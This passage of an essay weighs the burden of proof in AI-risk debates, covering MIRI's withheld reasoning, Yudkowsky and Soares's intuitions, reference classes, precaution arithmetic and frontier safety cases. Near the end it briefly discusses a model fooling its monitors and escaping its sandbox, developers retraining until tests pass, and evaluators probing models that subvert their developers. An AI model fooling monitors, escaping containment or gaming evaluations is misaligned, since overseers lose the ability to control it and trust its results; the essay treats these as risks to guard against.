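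Soares's other reasons had more to do with speed. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences they hadn't checked, and reported thinking more freely in closed rooms where everyone knew nothing would get out. Writing for outsiders also took time, and he doubted that many people would benefit from half-formed ideas.

MIRI was also very cautious about what it released. Board member Anna Salamon described how anxiously it had checked logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, even though the work involved no practical engineering. Soares admitted that some such fears looked paranoid or silly in hindsight. So when MIRI withholds something as possibly dangerous, an outsider learns more about MIRI's caution than about the danger.

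The policy mainly covered technical research, in which MIRI wrote software to test its ideas and looked for a more transparent alternative to gradient descent. It didn't cover the basic case for pessimism, and Soares made his comparison between AI training and evolution in the same announcement.

The private work could still have affected how confident MIRI's researchers were. In December 2020 MIRI reported that the programme had largely failed. A failed three-year attempt by able people is some evidence that a problem is hard. But outsiders never saw the attempt, so they can't tell whether it failed because alignment is hard or because the approach was poor.

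MIRI later became much more open. It published the 2021 conversations, and by 2024 its strategy relied on persuading the public. Soares moderated the first conversation. According to its preface, the editors removed nothing of substance except the names of people who didn't want to appear.

Yudkowsky did hold some things back, however. He was reluctant to speculate in print about clever ways to build AGI, and he told Ngo that anyone who knew what the next breakthrough would be should tell only a few carefully chosen people. A person can follow this advice and still explain why alignment would fail.

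The two are harder to separate for the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Soares uses that difference to define dangerous intelligence, so a good account of it would greatly help his readers. In another of the conversations, Ngo and Yudkowsky had to work around Yudkowsky's view that explaining his own model of the difference would be a mistake. If he thought the explanation would help somebody build AGI, he had a reasonable motive for withholding it, but readers then have to judge the sharp left turn without one of its most important parts.

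He also withheld a plan for political reasons, unrelated to dangerous knowledge. He believes that whoever first builds AGI will have to do something drastic to stop others from destroying the world with it. In the first conversation, he discussed a stand-in example instead of the plan he had in mind. He explained that both were politically unacceptable, but that with the stand-in he could tell angry listeners he didn't really intend to do it. This may be tactful, but it makes it harder for others to check his claim that no safer plan would be powerful enough.

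### Knowledge that comes from practice

Yudkowsky says he can't put some of his reasons into words. He told Ngo that some ideas "defeat my abilities as an explainer". He said Ngo would need to do "homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe" to understand what he means by utility, which is roughly the weight a mind gives to different outcomes when it makes plans.

Yudkowsky did suggest one exercise: find people or other agents whose choices seem inconsistent and work out how to take their money. Suppose somebody prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a plum and a plum to an apple, and will pay a penny to swap any fruit for one they like better. They start with an apple and pay to swap it for a plum, then the plum for a pear, then the pear for an apple. They now have what they started with and are three pence poorer. He thought that doing this exercise a few dozen times might give Ngo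 the right intuition.

Anyone can try the exercise and learn something about why capable agents might have consistent preferences. But it doesn't show that gradient descent will produce such an agent, or that the agent's preferences will conflict with its developers'. Yudkowsky may have learned more from his practice than the exercise can convey, but then Ngo needs some other way to check whether what he learned is correct.

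Yudkowsky also argued that Ngo could change his mind before learning the details. Ngo thought that an AI might become far better than people at proving theorems without having any goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo didn't know what proving theorems and pursuing goals have in common, so he was bound to underestimate how closely they are connected. Yudkowsky thought Ngo should therefore expect the details to make the connection seem closer.

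Ngo answered that ignorance can also cause the opposite mistake, because people who don't know how various abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed and added that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would expect any thinking creature that can see to also be able to hear.

Suppose Ngo puts the chance that the two abilities appear together at 40%, and expects that learning Yudkowsky's theory would either raise it to 80% or lower it to 20%. To be consistent, he must give the rise to 80% a probability of one third, since 1/3 × 80% + 2/3 × 20% = 40%. Yudkowsky can raise Ngo's estimate now only by showing that this rise is more likely than one third, which requires evidence that the theory is good. This is why Ngo kept asking what the theory had successfully predicted.

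A reader of the exchange shared Yudkowsky's sense of what makes a theory powerful and, like him, didn't know a quick way to teach it. The reader recommended courses in physics and economics, and then practice applying their ideas to new cases. But when someone asked him for a nontrivial prediction, he gave one about bacteria.

Many bacteria can turn one nutrient into another and back again, and a full cycle often wastes energy. The reader predicted that a bacterium will suppress one direction or the other, depending on which nutrient is more plentiful. In general, biologists should be able to assign each substance a value so that the cell suppresses reactions that turn more valuable substances into less valuable ones. If they found an exception that served no hidden purpose, he would count it as strong evidence against expected utility theory.

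So someone can derive a test from an intuition even if they fail to explain it. We can't learn much about AI from the test about bacteria, but Yudkowsky could give outsiders a reason to trust his intuition by deriving a similar test for trained networks.

Ronny Fernandez says that human values have no short description, and he too appeals to practice, in his case practice at finding short descriptions. He adds that anyone who makes many attempts and is skilled enough to notice their own failures will find that the good outcomes we want are hard to describe briefly.

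This is at least something other people can try, but failing to find a short description is weak evidence that none exists. The first million digits of pi look random, and someone who didn't recognise them could search for years without finding a pattern, yet a program of a few lines can produce them all. Fernandez's practice would count for more if he had often judged that things had no short description and somebody had then checked those judgments.

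### Arguments left out to save time

Soares said in his 2022 post that he was "flatly summarizing" his point "instead of arguing for it". He wrote that the post might not convince people, and that he might have to go deeper into the counterarguments to convince them. He didn't claim that going deeper would be dangerous or impossible.

His *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) is about why training an AI not to deceive people might fail. The gaps he mentions in the post are ordinary ones and don't suggest that he withheld anything. He calls it a fragment of a longer answer and says there is much more to say about why it is hard to get AIs to solve alignment for us. He also thinks his short version is probably "a sazen of sorts", an accurate summary that makes full sense only to people who already understand the idea.

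Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center read a draft of *Deep Deceptiveness* and asked why the AI in Soares's example would get around its training in such an elaborate way. Soares called this a fine question, admitted that he had more explaining to do, and said they might discuss it later.

Soares's *Truth and Advantage* (2023) began as private notes for Holden Karnofsky. He published them months later with very little editing because he had concluded that he "apparently won't produce anything better".

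These are understandable decisions by a busy person, and unpolished notes are more useful to readers than none. But when an author leaves out an argument to save time, readers have no reason to assume it would have convinced them, and they can wait until somebody writes it down. Soares said in the 2018 announcement that explaining MIRI's thinking was no longer a priority, so he can hardly blame readers for wanting more explanation before they agree with him.

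### The critics' case and the defence

Critics object that nobody can look for mistakes in an argument they haven't seen. Private discussion among colleagues catches some errors but can miss others, because colleagues often share the assumptions that caused them.

Anyone can also appeal to private reasons. Suppose an engineer at an AI company says that unpublished experiments have convinced her that alignment is easy, but she can't share them because they would help competitors build dangerous systems. Someone who takes Yudkowsky's unexplained confidence at face value should take hers at face value too. If all we know about two people who disagree is that each claims to have good private reasons, their claims roughly cancel out.

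In 2018, Soares wrote that twenty years earlier, people who worried about AI had often talked nonsense when they tried to answer objections, and that serious scientists could tell ("correctly!", he added) that the worriers' ideas were still confused. He thinks the worry was justified all along, so by his own account a listener can reasonably refuse to accept an intuition that later turns out to be right.

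Defenders can reply that experts often know things before they can explain them. Soares cites Michael Faraday, whose intuitions about electricity and magnetism filled hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams before James Clerk Maxwell turned them into equations. He also cites Archimedes, who did useful work in calculus some two thousand years before anyone made it a simple, teachable subject.

Both examples are sound, but neither man relied on intuition alone. Faraday moved magnets through coils of wire and watched a needle jump, and other people could repeat his experiments without sharing his picture of what was happening. Archimedes discovered some of his results by imagining shapes balanced on a lever. He told Eratosthenes that this method wasn't a proof, and then proved the results by geometry.

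In a more recent comparison, Yudkowsky told Ngo that superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting political events, do well on murky questions, often without a clearly stated theory. That is true, but we know they do well because researchers scored thousands of their forecasts. So a forecaster can earn trust without explaining every judgment, provided that someone checks the forecasts against what happened.

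Secrecy can be reasonable as well. In 1940, American physicists worried that papers on uranium might help Germany build an atomic bomb. They set up a committee to review such papers before publication, and journals held back the ones that seemed dangerous. Some appeared after the war with the dates on which the journals had received them. Few people now think the physicists should have published everything at once. But other physicists still scrutinized the papers, and their authors could later show what they had known and when.

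### When a stranger should defer

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein disagreed for years about how far to trust expert intuition. In 2009 they concluded that it is trustworthy when the expert works in a fairly regular environment and has practiced for a long time with good feedback. A chess player quickly finds out that a move was bad, but someone who predicts the distant future may never find out that a prediction was wrong, and can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

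MIRI's researchers get good feedback on their mathematics because proofs can be checked, and their published work on logical induction is a reason to trust their judgment about similar problems. They have had much less feedback on how training shapes the goals of a very capable AI, because nobody has built one. When Yudkowsky thinks he has found a flaw in a plan for aligning such a system, he usually has to rely on his own judgment that the flaw is real. He could get better feedback by predicting how current models will fail under a new kind of training and having someone run the experiment.

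A record of scored forecasts can partly make up for withheld reasoning. Yudkowsky's wager with Christiano showed that his record on AI gives outsiders only a little reason to prefer his judgment, and none of that record directly concerns alignment failing as abilities spread. Some of his forecasts are also hard to score. In 2021 he told Ngo that he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised. Waymo was already selling driverless taxi rides in Phoenix by then, so he must have meant something broader, perhaps the sale of cars to the mass market, which he had mentioned in an earlier conversation. Whether the prediction has failed depends on what he meant.

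Agreement among experts is stronger evidence if they reached their opinions separately. Suppose each expert's support for a claim is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Three independent experts give a likelihood ratio of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which should move someone from 50% to 89%. If two of them believe the claim only because the third told them, the ratio is still 2, which should move that person only to 67%. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger all work at MIRI and have discussed these questions together for years, so their agreement counts for less than three separate opinions. Christiano, Ngo and Shah also know the field well, and none of them shared MIRI's confidence in the sharp left turn after these debates.

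When reasons really are too dangerous to publish, the best substitute is to show them to people whom outsiders trust. In 2018 Soares mentioned the possibility of sharing results with selected groups, including other safety researchers who work in private. For this to reassure a sceptic, at least some reviewers should not already agree with MIRI, and they should be free to say publicly whether the material changed their minds.

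People have made partial attempts at this, mostly with reasons that were hard to explain rather than secret. Yudkowsky worked with Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy on conveying his intuitions about how abilities generalize, and reported that the work taught him how much there was to convey. Karnofsky summarised Soares's argument largely to Soares's satisfaction and still wasn't convinced, which is some evidence against the idea that people would share Soares's confidence if they understood him.

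MIRI could also prove that it had made a forecast without revealing what it was. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, and two years later he gave the solution. Today a researcher can put a written forecast and some random text through a hash function, which turns them into a short string from which nobody can recover the original. She publishes the string now and the text later, and anyone can confirm that they match. She would also have to say at the start how many forecasts she had hidden. Otherwise she could commit to ten incompatible ones and reveal only the one that came true.

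Yudkowsky and Soares therefore meet these conditions only in part. Their experience is a good reason to hear them out, and perhaps to pay somebody to help write their arguments down, but it doesn't justify adopting their level of confidence. Yudkowsky made a similar point to Ngo about his own reasoning. When he is lost in a forest, he guesses which way is north, but he says it would be a mistake to walk as confidently as if he had a detailed map.

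### How much the 2025 book made public

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares rely much less on readers taking their word. They argue from public material, such as human evolution, the behaviour of trained models and past engineering disasters. In the online supplement they answer common objections one at a time, which Soares had declined to do in his 2022 post. Because the argument was public, Joe Carlsmith could reconstruct its core and dispute one of its steps, and Barnett and colleagues could attack the examples.

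This mostly filled the gaps Soares had left to save time, at least for the broad claim that training will give AIs the wrong aims. It did less to support the argument for the sharp left turn itself. Yudkowsky and Soares describe intelligence by what it does, which is predict and steer events, but they don't offer a detailed theory of what separates a human mind from a chimpanzee's. They may think publishing such a theory would be dangerous, or they may not have one.

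The book uses parables and invented stories partly to try to convey intuitions that are hard to state directly, but the stories don't give readers the authors' years of practice at thinking about the problem.

Reviewers such as MacAskill have found the risk real but asked where the near certainty comes from. Suppose the published arguments leave a careful reader with a 20% estimate of the chance of disaster. To reach 95%, the reader would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of 76, because the odds would have to rise from 1:4 to 19:1. If Yudkowsky and Soares have private evidence that strong, they should at least show it to a few sceptics who can report on it. If they have no such evidence, they have to justify the full 95% with published arguments.

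## Who has to prove what

A reader may want governments to restrict AI development even if the published arguments don't raise their estimate from 20% to 95%. Courts often act on less than near certainty. In the United States, police can get a search warrant if they show probable cause, and a civil jury can award damages if it finds a claim more likely true than not. A criminal jury should convict only if it has no reasonable doubt, so evidence that justifies a search may not be enough to convict.

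People who argue about the burden of proof can mean the burden of changing someone's belief or the burden of justifying an action. To change someone's estimate of how likely a claim is, a person has to offer evidence that would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. When the question is whether to build something or forbid it, somebody has to justify that choice, and how much evidence they need depends on how bad a mistake would be.

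On the question of what to believe, both sides have the same burden of proof, and neither side's estimate is the default. Someone who puts the probability of doom at 20%, the top of Barnett's range, would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16 to move to 80%, the bottom of the range he attributes to several people at MIRI. Moving from 80% to 20% would take equally strong evidence in the other direction.

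The two sides often answer different questions. The reader who brought up Leonardo da Vinci admitted not knowing how to ensure that a superintelligence would be aligned, and thought that was reason enough for caution. In reply, Barnett objected only to a figure above 80%. Both could be right, because the reader was talking about what to do and Barnett about what to believe.

Barnett also thought it premature to shut down a whole field because of informal arguments. He was also reluctant to do so because he expects AI to be very good for people alive today, which would count against a halt even if MIRI's arguments were rigorous.

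The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that before scientists accept a hypothesis, they have to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, we want to be surer that a medicine contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Richard Jeffrey replied three years later that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses at all, because they can state a probability and let other people decide what to do with it. Jeffrey's advice suits this dispute, because people can agree on some precautions without agreeing on the probability of a sharp left turn. Even if they agreed on the probability, they might disagree widely about how harmful a halt would be.

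### The record of earlier technologies

Barnett gets his low starting probability from a reference class, a set of past cases he treats as similar to the new one. In the Mechanize essay, the class includes cars, planes and electricity, which people made safer by releasing them, watching what went wrong and fixing it. US road deaths, for example, fell from about 24 per 100 million miles driven in 1921 to a little over one now.

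But engineers could learn from crashes because other people survived to study them. The fact that humans haven't gone extinct is also limited evidence, since nobody would be here to consider it if we had. Philosophers disagree about how much to allow for this.

Defenders of the sharp left turn say cars are the wrong reference class, because no car has ever been better than people at making plans. History has no case of humans meeting a more capable species. The closest comparison is what happened to other animals when they met us, and the results were mixed. Neanderthals died out, chimpanzees are endangered, and chickens are more numerous than ever, though few people would want to live as they do. These cases all involve the same capable species, so they are hardly independent.

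The prior depends mostly on how much weight each class gets, which statistics about cars can't settle. Suppose the record of ordinary technology implies a 1% chance of catastrophe and the record of more capable species implies 50%. Giving the second class a tenth of the weight produces a prior of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%. Equal weights produce 25.5%. Barnett could give the second class almost 39% of the weight and still be under 20%, while nobody could reach 80% from these figures without further evidence.

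Barnett and colleagues also give an example with more capable agents. If people engineered their children to be smarter for many generations, their descendants could eventually defeat everyone else easily. But people could notice problems and change course at many stages along the way, so they would have more than one try. This is a better comparison than cars, but a human generation takes more than twenty years, and the engineered children would grow up among ordinary adults. AI companies often replace their best model within months. The example supports optimism about AI to the extent that people can find and fix faults that quickly.

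### The claim that alignment will hold

Critics ask Soares to show that alignment will fail to generalize. His allies can answer that "alignment will generalize too" is also a claim about systems nobody has built, so it needs just as much support. If Soares's argument is weak, that is a reason not to be sure alignment will fail, but it isn't a reason to expect it to succeed.

Barnett and colleagues use an analogy to support their view that you get what you train for. They say that a person raised in a culture that considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too, and that training works the same way.

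Medieval Europe is a good test of this example. The Church condemned lending at interest as a sin, and most people learned to disapprove of it. But Italian bankers found they could lend in one currency, take repayment in another and build their profit into the exchange rate. Theologians argued for centuries over which of these contracts were sinful. The upbringing had worked on the cases it covered, but people became unsure what it required once clever people invented new ones. Barnett and colleagues are right that upbringing predicts a lot about what people value, but their example doesn't show that it will predict what a very inventive system does with its values.

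Soares's allies also appeal to the custom that whoever builds something must show it is safe. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in many other countries. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the Food and Drug Administration, found the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more. She had no proof that the drug harmed unborn children, but she could refuse approval without even believing it was dangerous, because the company had to prove it was safe. By the end of 1961 doctors elsewhere had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which were eventually found to have affected thousands of babies.

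The custom isn't universal. In the United States, an aircraft maker has to convince a regulator before a new model can carry passengers, but a car maker certifies its own cars before selling them. Both technologies are in Barnett's reference class. Governments tend to demand proof in advance when a single failure could kill many people or when buyers can't judge the danger for themselves. Both conditions seem to apply to very capable AI. That is a good argument for putting the burden of action on its developers, but it doesn't make the sharp left turn more probable.

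### Soares's remark and the plate of cookies

After listing the usual objections to his comparison with human evolution, Soares declines to argue further and says that failing to believe in the hard problem is a "surefire way to avoid tackling it". That is true, but we would expect sceptics to neglect the problem whether or not it is real, so their neglect is no evidence either way. If Soares meant the remark as an answer to the objections, it would shift the burden of proof onto people who had just given him reasons for doubt.

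A more charitable reading is that he was explaining his pessimism. He thinks humanity could solve the problem, and despairs mainly because almost nobody is trying. On this reading, the remark describes what follows if he is right, and he says openly that he is offering it instead of further argument.

Someone could also argue that we should work on the problem just in case, because we may all die if we ignore a real problem, whereas working on an unreal one would only waste some researchers' time. But Soares can't use this argument when the probability is small, because in a footnote he rejects the view that the high stakes justify working on AI risk even if the chance of disaster is tiny. He thinks the chance is very large, so he still needs to give reasons to believe that.

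The Mechanize essay puts the burden of proof on the other side, using the example of a coworker who shares cookies and whom nobody suspects of poisoning them. Barnett and colleagues note that someone could argue that most possible goals related to sharing cookies are not generous, just as Yudkowsky and Soares argue that most goals behind an AI's friendly manner would turn out badly. They are right that this argument shouldn't worry anyone in the office. If one office baker in a billion is a poisoner, and poisoners and generous people both bring cookies, then seeing the cookies doesn't change the odds.

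The example shows that counting possible motives is a poor way to estimate a probability. But the hidden motive in it is implausible only because the starting odds are low. To conclude that a hidden motive in an AI is just as implausible, we would have to assume similarly low starting odds for AIs, which is what the two sides disagree about.

The example is also little help in deciding how to act. Suppose someone in the office has a severe nut allergy. She thinks there is only a 5% chance that the cookies contain nuts, but she asks what is in them before she eats one. She isn't accusing anyone, and nobody would tell her to prove that there are nuts. The baker knows the recipe and can answer in a moment, while a wrong guess could kill the woman with the allergy.

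Barnett and colleagues make the same jump from belief to action at the end of their essay, where they say that ideas with so little evidence are a poor basis for public policy. That is a fair criticism of a policy that makes sense only if doom is nearly certain, but a much weaker case may be enough to justify less burdensome policies.

### When a precaution pays

If a precaution costs 1 unit and completely prevents a loss of 100, its expected benefit is 100p, where p is the probability of the loss without it. It pays when 100p is greater than 1, so when p is above 1%. For a precaution that costs C and removes a fraction e of the risk of a loss L, the condition is

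p > C / (eL)

The table applies this to a loss of 100 units and two people, an optimist who puts the risk at 15% and a pessimist who puts it at 85%.

| Cost of the precaution | Share of the risk it removes | Pays if the risk is above | Optimist (15%) | Pessimist (85%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 1% | Take it | Take it |
| 1 | A tenth | 10% | Take it | Take it |
| 30 | All | 30% | Refuse | Take it |
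| 30 | Half | 60% | Refuse | Take it |
| 60 | Half | Never (the formula gives 120%) | Refuse | Refuse |

The optimist and the pessimist agree about the easy precautions and about the last one. They disagree only about the burdensome ones in between, and the obvious candidate is a long halt to AI development. People who expect AI to cure major diseases will think a halt sacrifices a lot, and people who expect governments to break the agreement will think it is unlikely to work.

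A precaution can also create a new danger. In his second essay on pacing AI development, Dario Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Suppose the precaution in the fourth row brings a 10% chance of a different loss of 100 units. That adds an expected loss of 10 units, so the precaution is now worth taking only if the original risk is above 40/50, or 80%. The pessimist at 85% would still accept it, but barely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wishes Amodei would say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined, which would remove this danger.

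The calculation also depends on the size of the loss. If we value human extinction at a billion units instead of 100, a precaution that uses up 1 unit is justified at a probability of one in a billion, and we would have to take seriously almost any story in which everyone dies. The same reasoning would support opposite precautions, since someone can always tell a story in which a halt leads to extinction. To decide between them, we would have to ask which story is more probable.

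None of this is a reason to change an estimate of p. People insure houses they don't expect to burn down, and doubling the premium doesn't make a fire less likely. A pessimist who shows that a precaution is worth taking at a 5% risk would still need separate evidence that the risk is 85%, as would a critic who argues that alignment will generalize after showing that a halt would be ruinously expensive.

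It also matters who does the calculation. If a disaster would do 100 units of damage to the world but the company responsible could lose at most 10, a precaution costing the company 1 unit is worthwhile for the world when the disaster's probability is above 1%, but for the company only when it is above 10%. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz accepts that training may do some damage to outsiders if OpenAI can pay for it and does, but he sees potentially unlimited damage as a different matter. Courts can make a company pay after an ordinary accident, but there would be no courts after an extinction. Even after an ordinary accident, under the fault-based liability Amodei supports, the company would owe damages only if it had failed to take reasonable care.

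### Safety cases

In aviation and nuclear power, companies often carry the burden of proof by writing a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts: the objectives a system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds.

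According to the same paper, a developer can argue that its current systems aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. For much more dangerous systems, it would have to argue that its safeguards work or that the systems won't use their abilities to do harm. The sharp left turn, if it happened, would undermine all of these arguments. The system would gain abilities that its developers hadn't found in tests, and its good behaviour would fail along with the safeguards that depend on it. The range of new abilities is a particular problem, because a safety argument that holds in one kind of situation may not apply to others where the system has begun to work well.

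Anthropic published sketches of such arguments in 2024. It thought a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably infeasible, but wanted a checkable argument that would ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Soares calls it silly to seek provable guarantees, so neither side is asking for strict proof.

Companies at first tied their duties to the abilities measured in their models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced this idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the resulting policies, which are meant to keep risks at an "acceptable level". Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, for example, the company won't release a model with a "High" level of a dangerous ability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI takes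 on the burden of proof, but only after somebody has found that the model has reached one of these levels.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI moved the burden of proof to an earlier stage. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said it was working towards full safety cases, and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover this stage of training but not a model's later use.

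Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI reviews a case. Another member of the team writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument, and the people responsible for the training run must respond. The case then goes to the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head of research, each of whom can veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the case, OpenAI should be ready to pause every run that relies on it.

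Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a narrower practice that month. He says in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead* that the company writes safety cases before runs "we expect to significantly increase capability". That may be sensible for most purposes, but a sharp left turn could come from a run that nobody expected to increase capability much.

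Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, still thought OpenAI had the burden of proof backwards. By his account, the company assumes its training must go ahead and then tries to minimize incidents. Heelan would allow training only with a guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems. If that guarantee is hard to give, he considers that the company's problem.

By November OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it trains its frontier models without live internet access and uses several layers of protection. If four independent layers each fail one time in ten, all four fail together only once in 10,000. But if there is also a 1% chance that a single cause defeats all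 of them, such as a model that has learned to fool its monitors and break out of its sandbox, the chance of total failure rises to just over 1%, about a hundred times as high. A sharp left turn would be such a cause, so a developer can't justify a very low estimate by adding layers unless it can also show that such causes are unlikely.

Repeated testing can also make the evidence in a safety case weaker than it looks. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist describes a developer that runs the same tests on many versions of a model, using the results to adjust the training until most of the tests pass. Suppose an aligned model has a 90% chance of passing and a misaligned one has a 30% chance. A pass on the first attempt has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the developer can make up to ten independent attempts, an aligned model will almost certainly pass eventually, but so will 97% of misaligned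 ones, and the ratio falls to about 1.03. The adjustments may also make the model better aligned, but the developer would need tests it hadn't used in training to show that.

Outsiders have begun to check some of OpenAI's claims. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that the company signed agreements with four organizations in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it inside the company, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but complains that it falls short of the employee-level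 access Altman had promised.

At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that the whole industry bear the burden of proof. Its *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the plan would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The company warned that even a system designed to follow human intentions might be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding, which is a reason for caution that doesn't depend on a sharp left turn.

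OpenAI suggested measuring progress with perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each actual next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a lower number means better prediction. Developers could agree on a perplexity threshold in advance, so nobody could move it after seeing how a model behaved. But a small improvement in prediction might come with a large change in what a model can do outside its training, so perplexity would be a poor guide by itself.
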